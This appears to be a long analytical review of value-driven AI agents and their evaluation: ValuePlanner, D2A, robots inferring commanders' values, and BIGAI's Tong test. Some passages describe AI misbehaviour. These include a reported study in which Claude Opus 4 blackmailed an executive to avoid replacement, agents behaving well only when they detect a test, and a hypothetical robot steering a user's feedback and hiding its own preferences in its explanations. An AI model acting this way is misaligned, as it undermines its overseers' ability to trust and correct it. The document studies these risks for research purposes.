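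The experiments used five personalities. Each started one day rested and full, and another exhausted and hungry. Another language model, GPT-5-thinking, scored the value gained each day and guessed from the agent's actions how the agent ranked the seven values. "Preference alignment" measures how well this guess matched the real weights, with 1 for a perfect match. The last column of the table counts the different kinds of action the agent performed. The figures after ± give the spread.

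| Agent | Value gained | Preference alignment | Kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 ± 3.03 | 0.81 ± 0.14 | 7.27 ± 1.98 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 ± 5.09 | 0.76 ± 0.21 | 10.5 ± 2.74 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 ± 5.69 | 0.79 ± 0.17 | 10.6 ± 3.92 |
| D2A | 11.91 ± 4.88 | 0.75 ± 0.17 | 10.10 ± 2.30 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 ± 7.15 | 0.80 ± 0.17 | 16.07 ± 4.82 |

ValuePlanner gained 43% more value than D2A, the next best agent, but its actions matched its priorities no more closely than the other agents' actions matched theirs. ReAct gained the least value but had the highest alignment score. This is probably because the value measure adds up gains, so an agent that gets more done gains more value even if it is no better at following its priorities.

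This time, all the agents received the same descriptions of the values. D2A still clearly beat ReAct, but its advantage over the other baselines nearly disappeared, and it finished only 0.11 points ahead of Plan-and-Solve. The two studies used different worlds and measures, so this doesn't prove that the extra information explained D2A's earlier wins, but it makes that explanation more plausible.

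Most of ValuePlanner's advantage comes from the critic. Without it, the agent gained 12.42, barely more than D2A. Two rounds of criticism raised this to 14.61, and four rounds to 17.08. Reviewing the plan after each subgoal reduced the share of failed executions from 5.13% to 2.97%, but the agent gained more value without these reviews, at 18.30. Zhang and colleagues argue that the reviews make the day more coherent in ways the score doesn't measure.

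ValuePlanner's critic and its evaluator are both OpenAI models that use the same definitions of the seven values, so the agent might score well only because its plans suit the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked 13 people to compare pairs of days and say which better fulfilled each value. Their answers correlated strongly with the evaluator's scores. In another study, people watched what the agent did in 16 runs and guessed its priorities clearly better than chance. Both studies are small, but they suggest that people can recognize the agent's personalities, as GPT-5 can.

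### The language model in the middle

Zhu repeated his comparison of the crow and the parrot in the *Science* feature that BIGAI reprinted, this time with language models as the parrot. In both D2A and ValuePlanner, however, a language model does most of the crow's work of deciding what to do:

| Part of the theory's cycle | D2A | ValuePlanner |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing the values | Language model, from descriptions of desires | Language model, from seven weights |
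| Knowing the scene | Text from the Game Master | A complete list of facts |
| Setting the task | Language model | Language model |
| Finding a path | Mostly skipped, since activities are text | Fast Downward |
| Improving values and skills through experience | None | None |

BIGAI's researchers could defend this arrangement. The (C, U, V) framework allows neural networks as modules, and a language model is a neural network. They objected that language models had no values from which to generate tasks, and D2A and ValuePlanner add such values. In this view, the language model is just one component of a value-driven agent.

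But the arrangement brings back the values absorbed from training text, which He and colleagues hoped to avoid by writing value functions in advance. In ValuePlanner, designers write the word "stewardship", a short definition and a weight. GPT-4.1 then judges, based on its training, whether a particular act, such as throwing out an old toy, counts as good stewardship.

This also makes it hard to know where an agent's good behaviour comes from. If a household agent of this kind refused to give a toddler scissors, the refusal might come from a value in V or from the language model's safety training. In the second case, the agent's safety would come from the sort of system BIGAI set out to replace. Researchers could test this by changing the language model while keeping the weights fixed. If the agent's behaviour changed a great deal, much of its value system would lie outside V.

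Zhang and colleagues instead kept the model fixed and changed the weights. Starting from the same state, a "hedonist" spent its time on leisure and a "steward" cleaned. When they moved the weight from hedonism to stewardship in steps of 0.1, the agent's behaviour gradually shifted from one to the other. They also kept the personality fixed and varied the agent's condition, and an exhausted "achiever" slept before working on its projects. The weights therefore influence behaviour, at least in a predictable home.

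It is less clear whether language models accurately translate stated values into behaviour. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), a Peking University team that lists no affiliation with BIGAI, tested this in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*. They collected 1.1 million reviews, comments and visits to places from 15,571 users of Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare, had agents play these users, and compared the range of values in the simulated and real populations.

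When the agents did no extra reasoning about psychology, their values varied about 7% more than those of the real users. With two rounds of reasoning, they varied 35% less, and with four rounds 41% less. The averages also moved towards the extremes, so that a mild liking for novelty, for example, became a strong one.

Two rounds of the extra reasoning raised the accuracy of predicted Yelp ratings from 36% to 43%, but lowered accuracy on the sentiment of Reddit comments from 38% to 31%. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old, and a stronger one might exaggerate less.

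This finding raises a doubt about ValuePlanner's critic. More rounds of reasoning about values raised ValuePlanner's score, but a language model did the scoring. Zhang, Sun and colleagues warn that such a judge may share the agent's biases and score an exaggerated character as convincing, and they list D2A's evaluation among their examples. The warning is fair, though both D2A and ValuePlanner also had some human judges. A ValuePlanner agent with a moderate interest in order might therefore pursue it obsessively, for example by clearing away a family's half-finished jigsaw every evening, and still score well.

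Their own solution separates choosing an action from reasoning about it in words. A language model, fine-tuned on the records, proposes several actions, and a "value verifier" picks the one that best fits the person's values in the situation. The verifier learned from what real people with various values had done. For example, it might expect a wish to relax to outweigh a wish for independence after a long working day. With this method, the simulated values varied only about 1% more than the real ones. But the method depends on a very large collection of human data, so it offers little support for Zhu's hope of achieving "big tasks" with "small data".

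### What the experiments count as success

"Preference alignment" in the ValuePlanner study measures whether an agent's behaviour matches its own value weights, whereas "alignment" usually means matching what people want. A hedonistic agent can therefore score very well even if it plays all afternoon while the kitchen gets dirtier.

The D2A study rates agents more highly when their days seem natural, coherent and plausible, and the Context-Value-Action study rates them more highly when they resemble real users of social media. Resembling people is useful in games and simulated societies, which are the purpose of much of this research. It is a poor standard for a household robot, because it is natural for a person to skip the washing-up or take the last piece of cake. For an experiment set at a party, Wang and colleagues gave the D2A agent three more desires: recognition, a sense of control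 and a sense of superiority. These make a party guest more believable, but an agent that wanted to feel superior to the family it worked for would be at least a nuisance.

These agents imitate only part of human life. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that methods such as D2A and Context-Value-Action are driven mainly by plans, desires or events, so their behaviour is goal-directed. People also fidget, daydream and open the fridge for no reason. Adding such behaviour would make an agent more human-like, but it would not make the agent treat anyone better.

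ValuePlanner also avoids the hardest question about such agents, which is how they would behave around people, because it is alone in the house. The TongSim environment that Zhang and colleagues used contained no crying baby. Of the two Schwartz values that most concern other people's welfare, they dropped universalism and turned benevolence into an interest in plants, repairs and clean rooms. This is sensible for an empty house, but success there is weak evidence of how the agent would behave in an occupied one.

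A second resident would make the experiment more informative. The agent gains enrichment by turning on the light before it reads, and the evaluator credits it for preparing properly. If a baby were asleep in the room, the light might wake it, but nothing in the definition of enrichment would lower the agent's score.

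## Robots that infer a person's values while working

The agent in ValuePlanner knows its own values and has nobody else to consider. In another line of research by Zhu and his colleagues, the robots have no values of their own and work for a person whose priorities they have to discover during the task.

This line of research began with *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022). Zhu set the direction of the research, but it is only partly a BIGAI project. Most of the funding came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which wanted AI systems that could explain their decisions. Most of the work was done at two University of California campuses, and some of the analysis and writing was done after Zhu and two co-authors had joined Peking University or BIGAI. In *Fostering Robots' Value Alignment with Humans* (2022), China's Science and Technology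 Daily credited a Peking University team led by Zhu and wrote of putting a "heart" into machines.

### The commander and the scouts

Yuan and colleagues built a computer game with one human commander and three robot scouts. The scouts have to cross an unfamiliar map of 20 by 20 tiles, and they see what is on a tile only when they get close to it. They can also try to save time, investigate devices that may be bombs, explore the map and collect gold bricks. These goals conflict, since a detour to a device takes time.

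Before the game starts, the experimenters give the commander one of seven missions. Each mission is a set of four percentages, one for each goal, that add up to 100. Four missions had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one gave weight to everything except gold. The robots never see the percentages and begin by assuming 25% for each goal.

In each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. The robots then update their shared estimate of the mission. A scout follows its route if the commander accepted it, and otherwise uses the new estimate to plan another route and moves. The scouts can't keep proposing routes until the commander accepts one, because the commander would then be steering them remotely.

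The scouts propose whatever looks best under their current estimate of the commander's values. They might learn faster by asking about the routes they are least sure of, but Yuan and colleagues thought such questions would make the robots seem unreliable. Proposing the best guess also exposes mistakes. If bombs matter to the commander and all three scouts plan to walk past a suspicious device, the commander can see that their estimate is wrong.

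### How a yes or no changes the estimate

Let θ be the robots' estimate of the four weights, and let d list how much more progress the team would make on each goal with a proposed route than without it. The robots assume that the commander will accept the route with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β θ·d))

where θ·d is the weighted sum of the four differences and β measures how reliably the commander picks the better option. After the answer, they shift the estimate by

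change in θ = η β (a − P) d

Here a is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and η is the step size. The robots then adjust the weights, if necessary, so that none is negative and they still add up to 1.

Suppose a detour to a device gains 0.6 on investigation and loses 0.6 on time, with β = 10 and η = 0.02. If every weight starts at 25%, the gain and loss cancel and P is 0.5. If the commander accepts, the weight on investigation rises to 31% and the weight on time falls to 19%. The robots then estimate the probability of a yes to the next such detour at about 0.67. A second yes would add about 4 percentage points to investigation, while a no would subtract about 8, because a surprising answer changes the estimate more than an expected one.

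The robots also assume that the commander is trying to teach them. Three proposals allow eight combinations of yes and no, and a helpful commander would choose the one that brings the robots' estimate closest to the mission. The robots therefore compare the combination they received with the seven they didn't, which moves their estimate further in the direction of the commander's answer. Yuan and colleagues liken this to conversation, where someone who says they like warm coffee usually means they don't like it hot.

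The robots would need the true weights to calculate this push exactly. They use the estimate they have just updated instead, so a careless answer gets the same extra push as a thoughtful one. The experiment also can't show how much the extra push helped, because every participant played with robots that used it.

### What "bidirectional" adds

"Bidirectional" means that as the robots learn about the commander, the commander also learns the robots' current estimate of the mission, so that people can notice and correct errors in it.

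The robots make this possible by explaining their proposals. A brief explanation gives the main benefit of a route, such as being among the fastest 1% of the routes they sampled. A full explanation adds the drawbacks, such as less exploration and less gold, and describes how the robots' estimate of the mission is changing. The program builds these messages from templates, shortens those it has already used, and chooses among them partly by how satisfied the commander was with earlier ones. Relying on satisfaction is slightly risky because people may prefer an explanation that makes a plan sound good to one that shows its faults. But the content comes from the robots' actual planner and estimate, which limits this risk.

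Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned students from the two campuses to three groups. The robots planned and learned in the same way in every group and differed only in their explanations.

| Group | Explanation | Correlation between the robots' estimate and the mission | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | None | 0.2 | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief | Main benefit | 0.4 | 22.5 minutes |
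| Full | Benefits, costs and changes in the estimate | 0.5 | 32.3 minutes |

The correlation is Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Four goals form six pairs, and without ties a τ of 0.5 means that the robots put 75% of the pairs in the right order. A τ of 0.4 means 70% and a τ of 0.2 means 60%. (Some missions do contain ties, so these conversions are rough.)

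The robots' estimates improved in all three groups, and the two groups with explanations were ahead from a quarter of the way through the game. The estimates had largely settled by then, which is impressively quick for about four rounds, or a dozen yes-or-no answers, but they were not as impressively accurate. Yuan and colleagues say that the robots in every group ranked at least 60% of the goals' importance correctly at this stage, but if that refers to pairs of goals, guessing would get 50%.

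A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the weights are. The hungry agent in the earlier example cooked when satiety had a weight of 0.7. A robot that estimated this weight at 0.52 would correctly rank satiety above care but wrongly predict that the agent would go to the baby.

### Understanding the robots

Yuan and colleagues also asked the commanders to estimate the weights the robots were using. Commanders who saw only proposals were no better at this after watching the robots for twenty minutes, even though the game had only four goals. Those who received explanations improved, and those who received full explanations did best in the second half of the game. This suggests that it would be hard to check a household robot's values just by observing it.

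The results give weaker support to the idea that the two directions reinforce each other. If commanders teach better when they understand the robots better, robots with full explanations should have learned more than robots with brief ones. They didn't learn significantly more, although their commanders understood them better and played for almost ten minutes longer. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the game had used up the commanders' attention, or that eight possible answers were too few for the extra knowledge to matter. Another possibility is that explanations mainly help people understand the routes. A commander who knows that a route is fast can judge it without knowing the robots' estimate.

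Yuan and colleagues excluded 19 students who failed attention checks, leaving 148. For the main results, they dropped 13 more whose alignment scores were unusually high or low, leaving 45 in each group. Seven of the 13 had received full explanations. These results deserve some caution because dropping people based on the outcome under study can make an effect look clearer than it is. A safety researcher would also particularly want to know about the commanders whom the robots misread worst.

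Explanations made no significant difference to trust. Better alignment did not bring more trust in this game, although Peng and colleagues expect people to trust general AI when its values match theirs. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached their destination, so people had little reason to distrust them. They also leave it to later work to test whether better alignment improves performance in the game.

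### From scouts to housework

In BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), Luyao Yuan calls the study a first step that covered only one task, whereas a household robot would have to help with many. His co-author Xiaofeng Gao says the team wanted to try more tasks and physical robots. Yixin Zhu complains that a home speaker such as Alexa can repeat a mistake that a person has already corrected.

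Later research has moved towards the home. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of everyday household activities in which robots have to respect both a person's preferences and physical limits. For example, someone may want the best glasses on the top shelf, where the robot can't safely put them. Zilong Zheng worked on both this project and the scout study. Researchers outside Zhu's circle have also taken an interest. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Li, Shi and colleagues at Wuhan University of Technology, compares its method with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats alignment as a game between a person and a robot.

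*Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Embodied Agent-Human Adaptation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of hidden wishes in this later work. Yizhou Wang, one of its seven authors, also co-wrote the Tong test paper. The study uses HA-Desire, a simulated home where a language model plays the user. The agent can't see the user's desires, which are set on three-level scales, and the user makes vague requests and gives indirect hints. A user who asks for "something to eat" might turn down cake, saying that lunch was rather sweet, and the agent would have to work out what to bring instead.

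With three-level scales, five desires would allow only 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which eight perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could tell apart. But few people want to answer eight questions when they ask for a snack, so Wang, Huang and colleagues want the agent to learn quickly from fewer questions. Their program, FAMER, stores information relevant to the user's goals, reasons about the desires behind what the user says, and is designed to avoid unnecessary questions. Because the agent serves the same user repeatedly, it can use what it learned on one occasion to ask fewer questions on the next.

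Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) published the study as *Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Proactive Embodied Human–Agent Interaction*. Across several household tasks and different language models, FAMER succeeded more often than existing methods and used its interactions with the user more efficiently.

The tasks have become more lifelike since the scout study, but HA-Desire replaces the real person with a simulated user. This user has definite desires, which makes the agent's guesses easy to score. Its hints may also be easy for other language models to interpret. A real grandmother may say she isn't hungry because she doesn't want to be a nuisance, or may not know what she wants until she sees it.

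### A fixed list, a helpful person and cheap mistakes

The scout study supports BIGAI's claim that shared dimensions of value make preferences quick to learn, since the scouts soon found a rough ranking. But they knew the four possible goals in advance, so a decision made for any other reason would mislead them. Suppose a commander rejects a detour to a device because the route passes a hospital. Using the numbers above, the scouts would cut the weight on investigation from 25% to 19% and become less interested in devices everywhere else.

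The commanders were also unusually easy to learn from. These students knew their fixed mission and had no reason to mislead the robots. The experimenters had also decided what should matter to them, so the scouts only had to recover assigned priorities, which is easier than discovering a person's own. In a home, parents disagree with each other and change their minds, and a toddler who wants the scissors also gives feedback. A robot that assumes all feedback is meant to help it learn will learn to give the toddler the scissors.

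Mistakes in the game also had only minor consequences, so the scouts could start out valuing gold as highly as bomb disposal and risk a bad first round.

The stakes also determine how much a robot should ask. Suppose a robot is 90% sure what someone wants, and interrupting them does 1 unit of harm. If bringing the wrong snack does 5 units, acting without asking has an expected harm of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the robot should bring the snack. If the choice is between two bottles of pills and a mistake does 1,000 units, the expected harm is 100, so the robot should ask. An agent that has learned to ask few questions about snacks could be dangerous if it does the same with medicine.

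### Estimating values and having them

The scouts' planner scores routes only by the estimated weights, so competent scouts with a correct estimate do what the commander wants. An agent with its own V can estimate a person's values perfectly and still do something else.

Suppose a robot values tidiness and could vacuum the living room, which would raise that value by 0.9. The grandmother would dislike the noise, a loss of 0.3 for her, and would gain 0.6 if the robot kept her company instead. Let k be the weight the robot gives to her values, and 1 − k the weight it gives to its own:

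vacuuming: 0.9(1 − k) − 0.3k

keeping her company: 0.6k

The robot keeps her company only if k is above 0.5. A robot like the scouts has k = 1, the arrangement that Western researchers study as assistance games. It might start vacuuming because it thinks she likes clean floors, but once she objects, it corrects its estimate and stops. A robot with k = 0.4 vacuums even if it knows exactly how she feels, because vacuuming scores 0.42 and keeping her company scores 0.24. More feedback about her wishes won't help. To make it stop, somebody has to change k or the robot's own values.

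The two robots also have different reasons to welcome her feedback. A scout learns from a rejection what it should be doing, whereas a rejection leaves the tidy robot with a dirtier floor. If the tidy robot can predict her responses, it has a motive to ask on days when she is likely to agree, or to dwell on the health risks of dust. The scouts have no such motive, because they don't choose routes to influence the commander's answers.

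Explanations also become harder to rely on. A scout acts only on its estimate of the mission, so revealing that estimate reveals all its priorities. The tidy robot could describe the grandmother's wishes accurately without mentioning its own preference for tidiness, and she couldn't tell from that account that it was going to vacuum.

Researchers could test how serious this is with a small change to the scout game. They could give the robots a hidden preference for gold that makes up 20% of the weights they act on, with the estimated mission making up the other 80%. If a commander whose mission ignores gold rejected every detour to it, the estimated weight on gold could fall to zero, but the scouts would still act with a 20% weight on gold. The researchers could then measure how many commanders noticed, and whether explanations based only on the estimate made the hidden preference harder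 to spot.

Humanlike values would give a robot a better starting point than an even 25% for everything, as BIGAI's researchers could reply. It would suspect, before getting any feedback, that bombs matter more than gold bricks. But a robot can get the same advantage without having human needs itself, by using the list of those needs as a first guess about the person it serves and revising that guess as it learns.

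## How the Tong test measures values

The researchers who ran the scout game could check the robots' estimates because they had written the commander's mission, but nobody has a known answer to check against for the values an agent acts on by itself. BIGAI's method for identifying these values is the Tong test ("Tong" is Chinese for "general"), which Peng and colleagues proposed as a successor to the Turing test. Testers put the agent in a simulated home, give it no instructions and watch which tasks it sets itself.

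### From scene to score

In the Tong test, a task is a change from one kind of scene to another. The test platform creates a task by picking two points in fluent space, such as an empty cup and a full one, and building a 3D scene that matches the first. The scene starts as a parse graph, which the software fills with objects, people and their current states. It can recombine these to make new scenes without limit. In some scenes a real person takes part through a virtual reality headset, which makes events harder to predict.

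Each task tests an agent in up to six dimensions, five of ability (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning) and one of value. Each dimension has five levels. The ability levels are based on milestones of infant development and the judgement of AI experts, while the value levels run from survival to the good of the group. Peng and colleagues suggest that cleaning a table might need vision at level 2, motor skills and reasoning at level 3, and value at level 2. An agent's result is six numbers, each the highest level of task it can complete in that dimension.

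In an example of a value test, a cup stands dangerously close to the edge of a table. If the agent moves the cup to a safer place without being told to, this counts as a sign that it values safety.

Suppose an agent has reached level 3 in vision, 4 in language, 3 in reasoning, 2 in motor skills and 2 in learning, and that the testers rate the cup scene at value level 1. The agent comes in, notices the cup and pushes it to the middle of the table. Its result is now (3, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1).

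In the next scene, litter lies in a stairwell that several families share. The testers rate this at value level 5 because it concerns the group. The agent picks the litter up, and its value score rises to 5. Because the highest level counts, the agent would also have scored 5 if it had ignored the cup.

That rule works fairly well for abilities, because a child who can run can nearly always walk. Values don't build on each other in this way, since many people work tirelessly for a cause but neglect their own children. A separate score for each level would fix this part of the problem but make the result longer.

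An agent at a higher value level isn't necessarily safer. Unlike in vision, where a higher level means better vision, each value level covers a different kind of value. A family with a toddler might well prefer an agent that never gets past level 1 but reliably deals with hot drinks on table edges.

### Why did the agent move the cup?

The agent may have moved the cup because it values safety. It may also have picked up a habit in training, where moving things away from edges earned it points. Or it may behave well because it has worked out that someone is testing it. In the cup scene all three agents do the same thing, so testers need other scenes to tell them apart:

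| Scene | Agent that values safety | Agent with a habit | Agent that behaves well in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot tea at the table's edge | Moves it | Moves it | Moves it |
| Empty plastic cup at the edge, thick carpet below | Can leave it | Moves it | Can leave it |
| Open bottle of bleach in the middle of a toddler's play mat | Moves it | Leaves it | Moves it |
| Hot tea at the edge, and the agent is sure that nobody is testing it | Moves it | Moves it | May leave it |

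The scenes with the plastic cup and the bleach reveal when an agent is acting from habit. Only the last scene can reveal when an agent is performing for its testers, and that scene is by far the hardest to build.

Even an agent that really acts on a value may be acting on a different one from the one the testers had in mind. It could value keeping tables tidy or protecting the crockery. To find out which value it is acting on, testers would have to make the values conflict, for instance by having a vase wobble on a shelf while a toddler heads for the stairs.

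The cup scene involves no competition between values, because the agent gives up nothing by moving the cup. Testers would learn more if they made the agent give up a little more each time. If it interrupts its own work for one minute to deal with the cup, but not for ten, they can tell roughly how much weight it gives safety. BIGAI's researchers already use graded preferences in a different test. *TongSIM* (2025), which describes the institute's simulator, includes 7,000 seating problems. In each, an agent has to seat a group of simulated characters whose likes and dislikes come in three strengths. The scoring compares how well the agent satisfies the strong preferences with how well it satisfies the weak ones. This measures how the agent handles other people's priorities on request, but the same design would work for the agent's own.

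Failures are just as hard to interpret. An agent that walks past the cup may not care about safety, but it may also have missed the cup or not understood that it could fall. An agent with clumsy hands might try to rescue the cup and knock it off the table. Peng and colleagues offer a partial remedy, since their platform can supply standard modules for abilities an agent lacks. If every agent used the same modules for seeing and handling objects, differences in behaviour would be better evidence of different values, although the score would then reflect the agent and the borrowed modules together.

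*NormAct*, a benchmark that BIGAI's *Specialized Testing* lists among its methods, hides social norms in ordinary household tasks. The language models tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached the stated goal in 67.3% of cases but followed the hidden norm in only 26.4%. When the researchers added a module that worked out which norms applied to a scene before the model made its plan, the share of plans that reached the goal and followed the norm rose from 24.2% to 46.7%. The module presumably didn't change how much the models valued the norms, so they had mostly failed to notice them, which is a fault in U rather than V.

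### Training for the test and recognising it

Peng and colleagues let agents train in the same kinds of scenes that appear in the tests. They require the platform to generate new scenes for every test so that an agent can't succeed by memorising old ones.

New scenes stop an agent from learning that the blue cup in the third kitchen needs moving, but it can still learn that points tend to come from objects near edges, because that pattern holds when the software changes the cup, the table and the room. To rule out this habit, testers would have to keep whole types of danger out of training. For example, they could train an agent on scenes where the only danger is falling objects, then test it on a scene with a bottle of bleach.

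Generating new scenes doesn't stop an agent from recognising a test, because a new simulation still looks like a simulation. Peng and colleagues don't discuss this problem, which seemed less pressing in 2023 than it does now. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers put language models in a fictional company where a model could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. They asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Still, a tester who saw only the second group would have judged the model much too favourably.

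The published household tests are openly presented as tests. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample prompt that calls the testing system "Simulated Home Arena" and announces a series of tasks. This does little harm when the task is a jigsaw puzzle, which a model can't solve by adjusting its behavior to look good, but it could ruin the result of a value test.

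### A finite sample of endless tasks

Nobody can run an endless number of tasks, so Peng and colleagues propose a finite set that represents different combinations of dimensions and levels. Six dimensions with five levels each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A platform that runs thousands of simulations in parallel could try all of them.

Dangerous failures may be rare enough for a test to miss. If an agent behaves safely in 300 randomly chosen scenes, testers can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 1% of such scenes. A robot that meets twenty such scenes a day could still fail about once every five days. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 scenes without a failure.

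Simulation makes such numbers practical, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of scenes the software produces. Even an infinite set of scenes can leave out a great deal. If the software never combines a gas leak with a sleeping grandfather, for example, no number of successes will show what the agent does in that situation.

### Two outside comments

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who heads SingularityNET, called the test "fairly reasonable" in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023). He objected that it measures "human-capable AGI" and not general intelligence as such. He also doubted that any single test could settle whether a system is generally intelligent, and recommended treating such tests as useful tools rather than precise instruments like a thermometer.

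The first objection isn't very damaging for a household robot, which has to cope with human homes. It is stronger when applied to values. The scale starts with survival needs, so a machine that looked after people, had no wish to survive and let people switch it off would have an odd gap at the bottom of its profile, though many safety researchers would consider that gap desirable.

In The NESS's *Tong Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), the neurologist Steven Novella liked the direction of the test but said the paper describes features of general AI more than a test somebody could run. He would add theory of mind, the understanding that others have thoughts and feelings of their own. His model is the film *Ex Machina*, in which a robot has to manipulate a visitor into setting her free.

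Peng and colleagues mention theory of mind tests among those their platform could run, but the film shows why these should count as tests of ability. The robot would pass Novella's test by deceiving a person and escaping, which is about the worst possible result on a test of values. Theory of mind also makes values harder to test, because an agent that understands its testers can work out what they hope to see.

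Novella also argues that a narrow system with enough power and training data might pass any test of behaviour, so people need to know something about how it works as well. This seems right, and BIGAI's theory is well suited to such checks in principle. If an agent has an explicit V, testers can set its safety value to zero and see whether it still moves the cup. They can't do this with an ordinary language model, which has no separate V to adjust, and BIGAI has mostly tested language models.

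### What BIGAI has published

The test has changed a good deal since the paper. According to BIGAI's *Latest Updates*, the institute launched the platform at Beijing's Zhongguancun Forum in April 2025 and opened a public website in March 2026. BIGAI's *General Testing*, a page on that site, now divides the test into three parts. Generalisation testing covers new tasks and environments, autonomy testing covers tasks the agent sets itself, and value testing uses the institute's own dataset to assess the direction of an agent's values and their stability under disturbance.

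The site displays two rankings, and both measure ability. One comes from the household study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who gave 17 language models eight kinds of task. The models received three camera views and a list of the names and positions of the objects in the room. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an average of 24.53 out of 100. It scored 68 for choosing gifts, which requires no physical manipulation, and 3 for working out by trial and error what a set of buttons did. The other ranking uses tasks generated for a particular scene. People scored 74.74 on these tasks, and the best model, o3, scored 67.70. The leading models on both lists date from 2025, so the rankings are of little use for judging newer ones.

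The household study relies on instructions except in two parts of its room-tidying task. In one, the agent had to tidy without instructions, and in the other it could explore freely. These parts come closest to the cup scene. But the researchers scored tidying by the share of items that ended up in the right place, and they published only one average for all six parts, so the results don't show what any model did without instructions.

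Scores also depend heavily on the version of the test. In *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) tested four models on eight tasks meant for children of five or six. They report scores approaching 30 out of 100 on simpler tasks such as the button task, whereas no model scored above 5 on the button task in the household study.

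The specialised part of BIGAI's programme measures values with ValueBench, which draws on psychological questionnaires. A questionnaire records a model's answers about itself, not its behaviour, so the answers could indicate honesty even if the model behaves deceptively.

No agent's value score on the Tong test seems to be public, including Tong Tong's. *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* (He, 2026) reports that BIGAI puts version 3.0 of Tong Tong at the mental level of a child of five or six.

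### A formula for self-set tasks

The most precise account of how to score an agent without instructions comes from a city standard, Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Specification of Visual Cognitive Ability Test of Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), which took effect on 1 September 2026. It has no value dimension, but it does grade the tasks that an agent sets itself in a home. The tester first draws up a list of the household's real needs, such as cleaning and safety, and gives each a weight. The agent then does whatever it likes until time runs out. Its score is

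score = αR + (1 − α)TC

R is relevance, the average similarity between the agent's tasks and the listed needs. TC is coverage, the share of the expected task types that the agent completed. The recommended value of α is 0.5.

To calculate R, a language model turns the description of each task into a list of numbers, and the tester compares these lists. For one self-set task g and needs h₁, h₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1,

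relevance of g = w₁ × sim(g, h₁) + w₂ × sim(g, h₂) + …

where sim is the similarity, from 0 to 1.

Suppose there are four needs of equal weight, each matching one type of task. Moving the cup has a similarity of 1 to safety and 0.2 to each of the other three needs. Its relevance is 0.25 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4. If the agent does nothing else, its coverage is 0.25 and its score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.325.

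A vague task, such as "do some housework", might have a similarity of 0.6 to all four needs. Its relevance is then 0.6, so it scores higher than the one urgent task in the room. Counting only the closest match for each task would avoid this. Coverage also favours busy agents, so a robot that sensibly leaves a sleeping household alone will score badly.

The standard improves on the five value levels in one respect, because it compares what the agent chooses to do with what the household needs. It recommends surveying users or experts to establish those needs. This comparison is closer to a measure of alignment than a level in a hierarchy of human motives is, but testers still can't learn from it why the agent chose the task.

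An appendix gives sample results for eight tasks that participants were told to do, but none for tasks they set themselves. Children averaged about 67%, and two unnamed language models averaged 30% and 20%.

The standard is also the clearest sign of interest in the test outside BIGAI. Peking University, iFlytek, ZTE and an Alibaba company helped draft it, alongside BIGAI and several of the Tong test's designers, including Zhu. But helping to draft the standard doesn't mean these organizations use it, and no independent laboratory appears to have published results from the Tong test so far.

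## Comparison with inverse reinforcement learning, assistance games and preference training

The Tong test's designers want to infer an agent's values from its behavior. Western researchers have worked for more than twenty-five years on the reverse problem of how a machine can infer a person's values from the person's behavior. Unlike BIGAI's agents, which are supposed to pursue their own values, these machines are supposed to pursue someone else's.

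### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, they hoped both to model how people and animals learn and to give machines a reward they could use to act well. They also argued that a reward usually describes behaviour more briefly than a list of actions does. A reward also transfers better to new situations. A robot that has inferred that a cook wants an evenly browned crust can adjust to an unfamiliar oven, while a robot that has only copied her movements will turn the dial to the same position as before.

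The original method assumes that the person acts optimally. Suppose a woman makes tea every morning although she also has coffee. A reward of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee would explain this. So would 100 and 99, or 0 and 0, because every choice is optimal when all drinks are worth nothing. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this rule gives tea 1 and coffee 0, which may exaggerate a mild preference. Ramachandran and Amir instead calculated a probability for each possible reward, so a robot could believe that she probably likes tea a little more and might like it a lot more.

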